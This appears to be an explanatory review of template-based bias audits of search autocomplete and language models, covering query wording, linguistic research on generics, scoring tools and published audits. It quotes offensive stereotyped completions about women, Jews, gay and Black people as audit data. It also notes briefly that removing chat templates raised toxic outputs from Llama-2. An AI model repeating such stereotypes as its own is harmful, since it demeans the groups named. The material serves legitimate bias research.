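# Template-based query design in bias audits: how verbs, sentence form and group labels change measured stereotypes in search and language models

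## What a template audit is and how its queries are built

A template audit tests whether a search engine or a language model portrays some social groups worse than others. The researcher writes a few sentence patterns with a blank for the group, such as "Why are [group]…" or "[Group] should…", fills the blank with the names of different groups, submits every query and compares the results. Each pattern is a template, the words that name the group are a group label, and the full list of filled-in queries is a query set. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, give the example "Why are Asian parents so", which a search engine completed with "strict". They used queries like this on Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo to build a list of about 2,000 stereotypes about 274 social groups.

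Template auditing is a branch of algorithm auditing. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 algorithm audits and defined them as empirical studies that investigate a public algorithmic system for potentially problematic behaviour. A bias audit tests for unequal treatment or portrayal of social groups. Taken strictly, Bandy's definition covers an audit of YouTube's search box but not an experiment on a model that the public does not use. Researchers call both "audits", though, and the query designs are much the same.

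The stereotypes an auditor hopes to detect are harder to define. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) starts from a common definition of a stereotype as a fixed, overgeneralised belief about a group of people. The belief can be favourable, as in "women are polite". Davani, Pérez-Urbina and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, break a stereotype into five components: the target group, the attribute, the association between them, the people who hold the belief, and the context that gives it meaning. A template query yields a group and an attribute, but usually very little about who holds the belief or where. That missing information matters because, as Davani and colleagues point out, an association can be over-represented without being a stereotype. For instance, YouTube's search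 box suggested "how often should a black man wash his hair", but nothing similar for other racial groups. Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2024), in *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions*, thought this might echo an old slur about hygiene, or might come from Black users looking for advice on textured hair.

### Why auditors fix the queries in advance

A fixed query set lets an auditor ask about different groups in matching words, which people seldom do in their own searches, and it doesn't require access to search companies' records of what people type. It also takes little effort to run. Ha and colleagues wrote scripts that opened YouTube, entered a query, saved the suggestions and closed the browser, and used them to run 84 queries for each of four racial groups.

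Other people can also rerun the same list. In *Algorithmic probing*, Rogers (2023) reran queries that had once led journalists and researchers to offensive Google results, to see whether those results had changed.

The main advantage of a template is that it lets an auditor change the group named in a query while keeping everything else the same. For example, the auditor can send "Should older women…" and "Should older men…" to the same system under the same conditions.

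### The parts of a query

A query in a template audit has up to four parts. The group label names the people. The verb sets the topic. With "is" or "are", the user asks what the group is like; with "does" or "do", how it behaves; with "can", what it is able or allowed to do; and with "should", what it ought to do. A question word such as "why" or "how" may come first. The sentence form is either a question ("Are older women…") or the start of a statement ("Older women are…"). None of these parts is neutral. For example, a user who asks a "why" question already assumes something about the group.

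An invented example shows how the parts combine. Suppose an auditor wants to compare older women with older men. Each group gets two labels, one with "older" and one with "elderly". There are three verbs (are, can, should) and two sentence forms, so the set has 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 queries. Half of them use the "older" labels:

| Verb and form | Older women | Older men |
|---|---|---|
| are, question | Are older women… | Are older men… |
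| are, statement | Older women are… | Older men are… |
| can, question | Can older women… | Can older men… |
| can, statement | Older women can… | Older men can… |
| should, question | Should older women… | Should older men… |
| should, statement | Older women should… | Older men should… |

The other twelve repeat the table with "elderly" in place of "older". Because every combination occurs, the auditor can pick out pairs of queries that differ in one part only:

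| Part that changes | One query | Its partner | Pairs of this kind in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Should older women… | Should older men… | 12 |
| Label | Should older women… | Should elderly women… | 12 |
| Verb | Should older women… | Can older women… | 24 |
| Form | Should older women… | Older women should… | 12 |

The queries "Should elderly women…" and "Older men are…" differ in group, label, verb and sentence form, so if their completions also differ, there is no way to tell which difference is responsible. Adding another form that begins with a question word, such as "Why are older women…", increases the set from 24 queries to 36.

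Published query sets are often less complete than this, which limits the comparisons they allow. Ha and colleagues combined twelve terms per racial group (among them "Black people", "Black man" and "Black girls") with seven patterns to make 84 queries for each group. Four of the patterns are questions and three are statements, because "does/do" appears only as a question. Their set therefore can't be used to test whether the effect of "do" differs between questions and statements.

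Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, used twelve question openings for 171 groups and no statements. They paired "do" and "should" with "why", "how", "what" and "where". With "are", they used "when" instead of "where", so the three verbs do not share the same set of question words.

*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) uses ten templates, all of them beginnings of statements, such as "XYZ worked as" and "XYZ was known for", where XYZ stands for the group.

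### How a search engine produces suggestions

Autocomplete is the search feature that offers ways to finish a query while the user is still typing. Google describes its version on a help page, and the process comes down to roughly these steps:

1. The system looks for common searches that match what the user has typed so far.
2. It takes into account the language of the query, the user's location, any recent surge of interest in the topic, and the user's own past searches.
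3. It may predict a single word or phrase instead of a whole search, using both real searches and word patterns from across the web.
4. Automated filters hold back predictions that look violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous. Staff remove offending predictions that the filters miss, along with close variations.

Several of these steps can produce a difference between groups that has little to do with prejudice. In a longer post, Google explains that "trip to New York" may bring up "for Christmas", while "trip to San Francisco" may bring up "and Yosemite". The predictions differ because people want different things from similar topics. Predictions for older women and older men presumably differ for the same reason.

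Location and search history can also affect the suggestions, so Ha and colleagues entered each query in a new private browser window without logging in, and collected suggestions through connections in five US states.

Researchers disagree about how much past searches shape autocomplete suggestions. Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij treat suggestions as evidence of what people believe, because people ask a search engine questions at home that they would not ask aloud. Graham (2023), in *The ethical dimensions of Google Autocomplete*, objects that suggestions do not simply reflect what users type, and notes that Google's methods, and even its name for the feature's output, have changed over time. Ha and colleagues go further, citing evidence that search volume may matter less than people generally assume and that some suggestions may not draw on earlier user queries at all.

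*On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues) describes the typical system as learning from both search logs and documents, without specifying how much weight each gets. Google does not give the weights on either of its pages. It seems safest to treat a suggestion as evidence of what the search engine shows people, and only weak evidence of how many people think it.

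An empty box is also ambiguous, because an outsider can't tell whether too few people have searched for anything similar or the search engine has blocked its suggestions, which researchers call suppression. Blocking also varies by group. Rogers found that Google heavily moderated suggestions about religion, ethnicity and sexuality but left ageist ones alone. The auditor in the invented example might therefore get plenty of suggestions, while one comparing religions might get hardly any.

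### How language models respond to an unfinished sentence

Language models have no search box, and what they do with "Older women are" depends on how their developers trained them.

A masked language model, such as BERT, fills in a hidden word. As the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it uses the words on both sides of the gap. An auditor therefore has to choose how the sentence ends, which a search audit does not require. Given "Older women are [hidden word].", the model produces a probability for each word that could fill the gap. The full stop after the gap favours adjectives such as "wise" or "lonely", while "Older women are [hidden word] drivers" steers the model towards a judgement about driving.

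A plain text-continuation model, the closest match to autocomplete, predicts each word from only the words before it. Sheng and colleagues used one, OpenAI's GPT-2. Given "The woman worked as", it adds a likely next word, then another.

The software usually draws each word of the output at random, according to the model's probabilities. Leidinger and Rogers, for example, took one sample of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per prompt, and a second run could well have ended differently.

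*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, stresses that language models continue a sequence of tokens whether or not they have had chat training. With a chat model, however, the software first wraps the text in a chat template, hidden formatting that marks it as a message from a user. Chat templates are unrelated to query templates. The model receives "Older women are" as a finished message from somebody who has stopped mid-sentence, and it starts a reply. It might complete the sentence, ask what the user meant, give a short lecture on generalising, or refuse.

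An auditor can get a model to continue a text in two ways. One is response prefilling, described in Raschka's *Why prompt templates matter*, which puts the unfinished text in the model's own turn. The other is to leave out the chat template. When Leidinger and Rogers did this, the number of toxic responses from Meta's Llama-2 rose from 1 to 136 on the same questions. A model's answer to a template query therefore means little unless the auditor also reports the format.

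### What auditors record

The simplest way to record results is to read the completions and sort them by theme, as Ha and colleagues did with 217 YouTube suggestions. Because reading is slow, most auditors use automatic scores when they have thousands of completions.

A sentiment score measures whether the overall tone of a text is positive, neutral or negative, regardless of whom the tone is aimed at. Sheng and colleagues therefore introduced regard, which measures how favourably a text makes the reader see the group it mentions. In their example "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", the sentiment is positive but the regard for XYZ is negative. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard for XYZ.

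How closely the two scores agree depends on the template. Sheng and colleagues had people rate GPT-2's completions for both. The rank correlation between the ratings was 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement) for templates about respect, such as "XYZ was known for", but 0.70 for templates about jobs, since job descriptions tend to use neutral words for occupations that people look down on. An auditor who measures only sentiment may therefore miss more bias with one template than with another.

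Sheng and colleagues trained the automatic regard classifier on only 212 sentences and tested it on 30, and it was right a little under 80% of the time.

A toxicity score estimates how likely a text is to count as rude, hateful or abusive. For years the usual tool was Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It returns a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming that half of all texts are. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that this number doesn't measure how severe the text is or how many readers would object to it.

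They also note that Jigsaw's early tests found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely for naming an identity. If the group label alone can raise the score in a template audit, two groups with identical completions can get different scores. Sheng and colleagues guarded against a similar effect in their human raters by replacing the group's name with XYZ before the raters saw the sentence.

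Fixed queries are attractive because they make an audit repeatable, but Perspective has also made audits harder to repeat. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, an auditor can rerun an old query set but cannot score the new results with Perspective.

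Finally, auditors record when a search engine returns no suggestions or a language model refuses to respond. Refusals can be hard to count. Leidinger and Rogers looked for them in two ways, by searching for stock openings such as "I'm sorry" and by having a second model classify each response. For the model Falcon, no responses were refusals by the first method and 29% of responses were refusals by the second. Some responses contained both a completion and a refusal. For example, Falcon completed "Why do Black women" with "are so angry?" and then apologised that it could not respond.

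### Where a difference between groups can come from

Suppose the auditor comparing older women and older men collects ten completions for each query and counts the unfavourable ones. In this invented example, "Are older women…" and "Are older men…" each return 2 unfavourable completions, while "Should older women…" returns 5 and "Should older men…" returns 3. For the same system, the auditor could correctly report no difference between the groups using only "are", a clear difference using only "should", or 7 out of 20 for women and 5 out of 20 for men using both verbs.

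Part of the pattern comes from the wording, because "should" draws more criticism than "are" whichever group the query names. If the auditor had asked "Should older women…" and "Are older men…", this effect would have looked like bias against women. Using the same wording for both groups prevents that mistake. It doesn't remove the other part of the pattern, which is that "should" increases criticism more for women than for men. This gap depends on both the system and the verb, and an auditor who used only "should" queries couldn't tell that it disappears with "are".

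## What verbs, questions and group nouns take for granted: linguistic theory and experiments with people

People understand a sentence differently when its verb, form or noun changes, even if the topic stays the same. Search engines and language models learn from sentences that people wrote, so auditors have reason to expect that the wording of a query will affect its results.

### What each form presupposes

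A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted rather than claims. Somebody who asks "Why are older women so lonely?" takes for granted that older women are lonely and asks only for the reason. Any reply that starts with "because" accepts the assumption, and a listener who disagrees has to object to the question itself. "Are older women lonely?" does not presuppose that they are. "Older women are lonely" is a claim, which a listener can simply deny.

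The grammar of each form also limits what can come next:

| Query | What the user takes for granted | What fits the gap | Invented completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why are older women so… | They have the trait, and to a high degree | A trait that comes in degrees | lonely |
| Are older women… | Nothing about the trait | A trait or a fact | at risk of falls |
| Older women are… | Nothing, but the user claims that what follows is true | A trait or a fact | good listeners |
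| Can older women… | Nothing about whether they do it | An ability or a permission | donate blood |
| Should older women… | Usually, that they have a choice | A duty or a piece of advice | lift weights |

Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij chose their templates with this in mind, noting in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* that their queries "already imply a stereotype". For groups of people they used "Why are [group] so", "What makes [group] so", "How come [group] are so", and two variants with "always" and "all". All five presuppose a trait, and "so" calls for an adjective. They then deleted completions that weren't adjectives, along with neutral ones such as "so called". This is a sensible way to collect stereotypes, but it can't show how often a more open query would produce one.

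"Can" causes a different problem because it can express ability or permission. "Can older men have children?" is about biology, while "Can Muslims eat gelatine?" is about religious rules. An auditor who uses "Can [group]…" for both groups may therefore compare abilities with permissions, even though the wording is the same.

Even the open forms are not quite neutral, because the user has chosen to name a group. As the philosopher Jennifer Saul discusses in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?* (2017), when a speaker mentions somebody's race or ethnicity, listeners usually infer that it is relevant to the topic, an inference linguists call an implicature. In Saul's example, a shopkeeper remarked that a friend's friend was Asian and abused his wife. Although the remark was about one man, it suggested that being Asian had something to do with the abuse. Saul allows an exception for social scientists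 who name groups to find out whether they differ. This exception covers auditors, but not most of the people whose searches and sentences a system has learned from.

### How much people read into a generic

Completing "Older women are…" produces a generic, a sentence about a kind or group without a word like "all" or "most" to indicate how many. The question "Why are older women so lonely?" presupposes that a generic is true, while "Are older women lonely?" asks whether it is.

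A generic statement about a group can be true without any fixed proportion of the group fitting it. Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes (2015), in *What a Loaded Generalization*, point out that people accept "Ducks lay eggs" but not "Ducks are female", although more ducks are female than lay eggs. People also accept "Mosquitos carry West Nile virus", though fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do. Adding "all" to a generic makes it false if there is even one exception. In an example from *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, one boy who doesn't play with trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks".

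Researchers still disagree about what makes a generic acceptable. In *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026) divide the theories into two camps. Pragmatic theories hold that people accept a generic if it passes on useful knowledge, for instance about a danger. Statistical theories hold that acceptance depends on how common the feature is in the group and in other groups.

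*Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment on generics, which Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman ran in 2010. Some participants read a generic about an invented animal, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. The average answer was about 95%. Other participants learned the percentage (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and judged whether the same generic was true. The average percentage at which they answered "true" was about 70%, and some accepted the generic at far lower levels. People therefore seemed to accept a generic at a much lower percentage than they inferred from hearing one. The gap disappeared when the sentence included "most".

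Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment and extended it to human groups. In their second study, 213 American adults answered questions about invented groups of animals or humans on a large island, with generics such as "Xs sleep under trees". The gap was about as large for humans as for animals. In a supplementary study without generics, participants expected the human groups to be more varied than the animal ones, so hearing a generic seems to have overridden that expectation.

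The 70% figure is based on the average of the levels at which each participant answered "true", not the minimum they required. A participant who answered "true" at every level would score (10 + 30 + 50 + 70 + 90) / 5 = 50%, even though 10% was enough. Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal, in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, argue that this way of scoring hid a gap for "most". Someone who takes "most" to mean "more than half" would answer "true" at 70% and 90% and score 80%, although 51% would have satisfied them.

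Reuter and colleagues therefore asked one set of participants directly for the minimum percentage that would make a sentence true, and another set for the percentage they would infer from it. In their first study, which had a final sample of 114 people, inferred percentages exceeded minimum percentages by around 10 points for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically". The gap for generics was not statistically significant. In a second study, with dangerous features such as "deadly red feathers", the gap was significant for generics and all four other wordings.

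An auditor therefore can't make a template harmless by adding "most" or "some". The wordings still aren't interchangeable, because readers in both studies gave higher estimates after generics than after "most". If this carries over from animals to people, someone who reads "Women are emotional" will think a larger share of women are emotional than someone who reads "Most women are emotional".

The evidence has weakened that people accept generics about dangerous features especially easily, which would help to explain why a few attacks can lead people to accept "Muslims are terrorists". *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments in which danger made people readier to endorse a generic, but probably by less than earlier studies had indicated. Reuter and colleagues found no sign that people set a lower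 minimum for dangerous features.

People may write a sentence such as "Older women are lonely" on thin evidence, and readers may take it to cover nearly all older women. An auditor therefore can't treat such a completion as an estimate of how many older women are lonely.

Templates about individuals avoid some of this. "The woman worked as", one of the openings that Sheng and colleagues used, is about a single woman in the past. None of its completions is a claim about women in general, though an auditor who collects many of them can still find a stereotype. Tense may matter too. In *Generics in science communication*, readers judged generic statements of research findings to apply more widely than versions in the past tense or with "might".

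### Do generics make groups seem different by nature?

Besides overestimating how many people have a trait, people can make the error of essentialism, the belief that members of a group share some hidden nature that makes them the way they are. In 2012, Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek tested whether generics encourage this belief. They invented a group called Zarpies so that participants would have no existing beliefs about it.

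*How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025) explains how these experiments work. Participants see a series of Zarpies, each with an odd habit. Some hear generics ("Zarpies love to eat flowers"), some hear about individuals ("This Zarpie loves to eat flowers"), and some hear no label ("This one loves to eat flowers"). Participants then say whether Zarpies are born with their habits and whether a Zarpie could be different. Both children and adults gave more essentialist answers after hearing generics, and the effect lasted at least several days.

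The 2012 study also tested the reverse, whether essentialist beliefs lead people to use generics. Wodak and colleagues report that adults whom the researchers had led to hold essentialist beliefs about Zarpies used more generics when describing Zarpies to children. If people do the same with real groups, human writing will contain more generics about the groups they essentialize than about others, and search engines and language models will have more text to draw on when completing "[Group] are…" for those groups.

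Wodak and colleagues build a philosophical account on such findings. They argue that a generic about a social group by default presents the trait as part of the group's nature, even if people's circumstances are the real cause. Generics pass essentialist beliefs from one generation to the next, and they are hard to refute because a counterexample doesn't disprove them. Someone who believes "Women are submissive" can treat every assertive woman as an exception.

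Saul replies that the experiments used the wrong comparison. "This Zarpie loves to eat flowers" is about one Zarpie, so it tells the listener less about the rest. It may even suggest that the habit is unusual, just as "This cat has a tail" would be an odd way to introduce cats to a child. To show that generics are special, researchers would need to compare them with "many Zarpies" or "most Zarpies". Hoicka, Saul and colleagues later tested such wordings. They concluded that generics, like other expressions for a high proportion, lead adults and to some extent children to generalise about a new group, but not to essentialise it.

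Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, also found a weaker effect than the essentialist account predicts. They described an invented group to 240 American children aged four to nine, using generics about either biological or cultural features. The children always concluded that the features were not accidental, but the youngest attributed them to upbringing, while the older ones attributed them to nature or upbringing depending on the kind of feature.

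Rhodes and colleagues answer that essentialism has several parts, so a study that measures only one of them can't rule it out. They cite an experiment in which children were told that striped hair came from being taught to paint it. Children who heard this about Zarpies in general saw the trait as more innate and less changeable than children who heard it about one Zarpie. They also point to recordings of parents. Parents who used more generics about gender had children with more essentialist views, even when the researchers counted only generics that went against stereotypes, such as "Girls play football". This finding is a correlation, and parents who talk about gender a lot may differ in other ways.

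The evidence that generics make people generalise is much stronger than the evidence that they make people essentialise. The dispute still matters for how auditors score results. An auditor scoring favourability would count "Women are great at maths" as favourable to women, but if Rhodes and colleagues are right, the same sentence could also encourage a child to see women and men as different kinds of people.

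### Descriptions that work as rules

A statement can also set a standard without containing "should", as when a parent tells a crying son that "boys don't cry". Wodak and colleagues call such statements normative generics and explain them by two meanings of the noun. "Boy" can mean anyone who meets the ordinary criteria for being a boy, or someone who lives up to an ideal of boyhood. A person can therefore accept both "Boys cry" and "Boys don't cry" without contradiction.

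"Women put their families before their careers" might be a description or a rule, whereas "Should women put their families first?" is clearly about what women ought to do. An auditor who compares "should" queries with plain statements therefore can't assume that only the "should" queries bring up expectations about how a group ought to behave.

### Verbs that describe acts and verbs that describe people

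The choice between "do" and "are" also affects how much a completion tells the reader about someone's character. Semin and Fiedler set out a scale for this, the linguistic category model, in *The Cognitive Functions of Linguistic Categories in Describing Persons* (1988). It has four levels, and the same incident can fit all of them:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Descriptive action verb: names an act that anyone present could see | Anna pushes Ben |
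| Interpretive action verb: also judges the act | Anna hurts Ben |
| State verb: names a lasting feeling or attitude | Anna hates Ben |
| Adjective: describes the person, with no particular act or other person | Anna is aggressive |

Descriptions further down the table reveal more about Anna and less about what happened, and they are harder to check. "Why do older women…" needs a verb, so its completions can come from any of the first three levels. "Why are older women so…" needs an adjective, the most abstract level. If an auditor finds harsher completions with "are", the reason may therefore be that adjectives sound more damning than verbs, whichever group the query names.

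Replacing a verb with its logical opposite can also change how many people appear to support the same policy. In *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941), Donald Rugg compared two versions of a question that pollsters had put to similar samples of Americans. When asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, 62% said it should not, but only 46% said it should forbid them when the question used that verb. Not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it, but "forbid" sounds harsher, and people seem reluctant to endorse it. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison in the 1970s, and later studies showed that the size of the gap varies with the topic.

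The same could happen with a template. An auditor can't simply reverse the answers to "Should the state forbid [group] to…" and add them to the answers to "Should the state allow [group] to…", even though the two questions look like a balanced pair.

### Nouns, adjectives and names for the same group

A group label can be a noun ("a homosexual") or an adjective ("homosexual"), and people usually infer more from the noun. Carnaghi, Maass and colleagues tested this in Italian and German in *Nomina Sunt Omina* (2008). When a noun rather than an adjective described a person, participants drew more inferences that fitted the stereotype and fewer that contradicted it. They were also less inclined to think the person might belong to other categories.

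Children respond to nouns in a similar way. Saul describes a study in which children heard either that Rosie "is a carrot-eater" or that she "eats carrots whenever she can". Those who heard the noun thought her carrot-eating was a much more stable part of her.

This matters when an audit covers several kinds of group, because their labels can differ in grammatical form. "Muslims" is a bare noun, "Black people" is an adjective with a very general noun, and "older women" is an adjective with a more specific noun. Rhodes and colleagues expect generics to encourage essentialism with plain nouns such as "boys" or "Muslims", but not with heavily modified phrases such as "hazel-eyed Brooklyn boys". "Older women" falls in between. If an auditor finds more stereotypes about Muslims than about older women, the type of label may explain part of the difference.

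Rewriting every label as a description would be only a temporary fix. Saul predicts that a phrase such as "person who follows Islam" would soon work as a label itself, much as "special needs" began as a careful description and became a name for a type of child.

Labels of the same grammatical type can also evoke different judgments. Hall, Phillips and Townsend compared "Black" with "African-American" in *A Rose by Any Other Name?* (2015). White participants associated "Black" with lower status, less competence and less warmth, and they viewed a criminal suspect more negatively when he was described as "Black" rather than "African-American". In American newspaper crime reports, "Black" appeared with a more negative emotional tone. The two labels don't cover quite the same people, since a Black Briton isn't African-American, so some of the difference may reflect whom readers had in mind. An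 auditor who swaps the labels also changes which people the query covers. Language models can also respond differently to two names for the same group.

### From human readers to machine output

These experiments tested people, and many used invented groups so that existing beliefs wouldn't interfere. An audit uses real groups, which people have already written a great deal about. The findings give good reason to expect certain patterns in what people write and search for, such as more character traits after "Why are [group] so…" than after "Can [group]…". A system trained on that material could reproduce those patterns.

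A system could also reverse the effect seen in people, for instance if a loaded "why" question triggers a search engine's filter while the milder "Are [group]…" gets through, or if a chat model challenges the presupposition instead of accepting it. *Generics in science communication* compared how lay readers, scientists and language models interpreted the same kinds of scientific conclusions, and found that their interpretations differed. An auditor can use the human evidence to choose which wordings to compare, but has to run the queries to learn how a particular system responds to them.

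## Audits of search suggestions

Researchers have been running queries like these on search engines since the early 2010s, mostly to learn which groups get the worst suggestions. Few set out to test the effect of wording. Most combine the results from all their wordings, so they can show that two groups differ but not how much of the difference depends on the wording.

### Question words mixed together

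The linguists Paul Baker and Amanda Potts published one of the earliest audits, *Why do white people have thin lips?* (2013). They typed a question word and the name of a group into Google's British site, for example "why are blacks", and collected 2,690 suggested questions about 12 groups. They sorted the questions by the quality each one mentioned. Baker's *In the press* (2013) lists "why do black", "do gay people" and "should jews" among the other openings, so the query set mixed loaded "why" questions with more open ones.

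The suggestions differed in topic as well as tone. Questions about Muslims and Jewish people tended to concern appearance or behaviour, while those about white people concerned sexual attitudes. The most negative stereotypes were about male, black and gay people. For example, Google completed "why do gay" with "men have high voices", "men lisp" and "people exist".

Baker and Potts also included a control, the word "people" with no group attached. According to their publisher's press release, Cision's *Don't be Evil?*, this control had the highest proportion of negative questions, usually about why people do hurtful things. This makes the other results harder to interpret, because some of the negative questions about men or black people may come from the word "why". People often use it to ask about things that puzzle or upset them. But a group can still be stereotyped if it has a lower proportion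 of negative questions than "people". Asking why people are cruel is a complaint about conduct, whereas asking "why do gay men lisp" attributes a trait to a particular group.

Combining suggestions from different question words can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist for any single question word. In an invented example, half of all "why" suggestions and a tenth of all "do" suggestions are negative, whichever group the query names. If Google returns 150 "why" and 50 "do" suggestions for one group, 80 of the 200 are negative, or 40%. If it returns 50 "why" and 150 "do" suggestions for another group, 40 of the 200 are negative, or 20%. The first group appears to be treated twice as badly, but only because Google returned more "why" suggestions for it. This problem can affect any audit that reports one total per group.

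Newspapers took the study as evidence that Google spreads prejudice. In *Beyond 'auto-complete search forms'* (2013), a post on the website of CASS, a Lancaster research centre, Potts objected that this reversed the argument. She and Baker thought that users might have made Google racist through their searches, and they had not studied how suggestions affect the people who read them. Shagun Jhaver, who co-wrote the YouTube audit, later worked on a study of those readers. Information Matters' *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026) reports that users see suggestions as the output of an opaque system rather than as neutral, and that they draw on their experience of social media when they imagine how a company should moderate them. Baker and Potts had similarly proposed that users should be able to flag offensive suggestions, much as they vote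 down comments on YouTube.

### Audits of gender

Also in 2013, UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, ran a series of adverts showing how Google completed sentences about women. Safiya Noble lists the completions in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). They include:

| Opening | Some of Google's suggestions |
|---|---|
| Women cannot… | be trusted, drive, be bishops |
| Women should not… | vote, work, have rights |
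| Women should… | be slaves, stay at home, not speak in church |
| Women need to… | be disciplined, be controlled, know their place |

Noble wrote that the campaign showed, perhaps unintentionally, how powerful search results are. But she objected to its premise that search reflects what users believe, because this drew attention away from the search engine's own responsibility.

As an audit, the campaign has no comparison group. All four openings lead into a rule or a limit, so they would probably bring up restrictions for many groups. Without results for "Men should…" and "Men cannot…", readers cannot tell how much worse the results are for women. Some completions may also have described real rules. In 2013 the Church of England did not yet have women bishops and Saudi Arabia did not let women drive, so a person who typed "women cannot be bishops" could have been reading about the rule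 or protesting against it.

The adverts are better suited to comparing wordings, because the group never changes. "Women should not…" led to things that women do or have, such as votes and jobs, while "Women need to…" led mostly to things that other people would do to them, such as controlling or disciplining them. This difference is at most a hint that wording matters, because there are only four suggestions per opening and the campaign had every reason to pick striking ones.

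Senjooti Roy and Liat Ayalon included a comparison group in *Age and gender stereotypes reflected in Google's autocomplete function* (2020). They entered search terms about older men and older women into Google in the United States and sorted the suggestions by theme. Suggestions about older men were mainly about romance and sexuality, while those about older women focused on changes in the body and on sexual and reproductive health.

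This is a difference in topic, and it is not obvious which group the suggestions portray more negatively. Older women looking for medical advice could have produced many of the health suggestions. Roy and Ayalon were concerned about readers as well as searchers, arguing that people absorb such suggestions without meaning to. Their themes summarise all the search terms together, so they do not show whether "should" or "can" brought up health more often than "are".

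In *Google Autocomplete Search Algorithms and the Arabs' Perspectives on Gender* (2020), Al-Abbas, Haider and Hussein ran a smaller audit in Arabic. They paired four openings (the words for "how", "why" and "what", and the particle that begins a yes/no question) with the singular and plural words for men and for women, and entered each pair into Google Egypt in September 2019. Google gave ten suggestions per pair, which made 4 × 2 × 10 = 80 questions about men.

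For women the total was higher because of a spelling problem. Some people who type the Arabic for "woman" leave out the hamza, a sign in the middle of the word. The researchers therefore entered both spellings, which gave 4 × 3 × 10 = 120 questions, or 110 after they removed ten duplicates. They sorted the questions into seven topics:

| Topic | Men (80 questions) | Women (110 questions) |
|---|---|---|
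| General questions about the gender | 36 (45%) | 35 (32%) |
| Religion | 6 (8%) | 38 (35%) |
| Biology | 15 (19%) | 25 (23%) |
| Relationships | 8 (10%) | 3 (3%) |
| Sex | 6 (8%) | 2 (2%) |
| Language | 5 (6%) | 3 (3%) |
| Star signs | 4 (5%) | 4 (4%) |

The biggest gap is in religion, and the extra spelling could have contributed to it. The ten duplicates probably came from the two spellings, since the men's list had none. If so, the second spelling, which differs by only one small sign, added 30 new questions out of a possible 40. Even if all 30 were about religion, removing them would leave 8 religious questions out of 80 for women, still slightly more than the 6 for men. So the spelling can't explain why women had more religious questions than men, but in the worst case it could explain most of the gap's size.

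The question word also seems to have affected which suggestions appeared. Most of the character traits that Al-Abbas and colleagues discuss come from "why" questions, such as why men lie, why men cheat and why women like gold. "What" led to questions about vocabulary and star signs, including what a Scorpio man likes in a woman. The researchers selected these examples and did not publish totals for each question word, so the pattern is only suggestive.

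Differences in wording can easily look like differences between groups. For example, Google suggested "how does a man determine the gender of the baby" for men and "does a woman determine the gender of the baby" for women. Only the question about men presupposes that they determine the baby's sex. But the suggestions also open with different words, so this pair doesn't show that Egyptians hold different beliefs about men and women. A fair comparison would use "how" suggestions for both groups.

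Al-Abbas and colleagues also found the question "why are men smarter than women" but no similar question in favour of women, and concluded that people in the Arab world see men as smarter. The data don't establish this, because Google showed only ten suggestions at a time and a missing question may have been less popular than those ten.

### One template across several search engines

Leidinger and Rogers used only one wording, "Why are [group] so", to query Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo for *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* (2023). They ran the queries in 2022, according to the abstract of a later talk, *How safe are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?*

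Leidinger and Rogers found that search engines heavily moderated suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups and peoples, but moderated those about age and gender much less. The less moderated categories contained negative suggestions and derogatory stereotypes. Google and DuckDuckGo moderated far more than Yahoo. The slides for their talk, *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?* (2023), give examples from each engine. Google completed the question about women with "sensitive" and "controlling", DuckDuckGo completed the one about men with "shallow" and "self-absorbed", and Yahoo completed the one about Jews with "cheap" and "rich".

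Every group gets the same words, so a difference in wording can't explain why one group has suggestions and another has none. The audit therefore ranks groups fairly for this one question, but a different question, such as "Can [group]…", could produce a different ranking.

Comparing several engines also helps in interpreting empty results. If Yahoo completes a question about a group and Google doesn't, it becomes more likely that people search for such things and that Google has blocked its suggestions. This isn't proof, since the engines have different users and methods.

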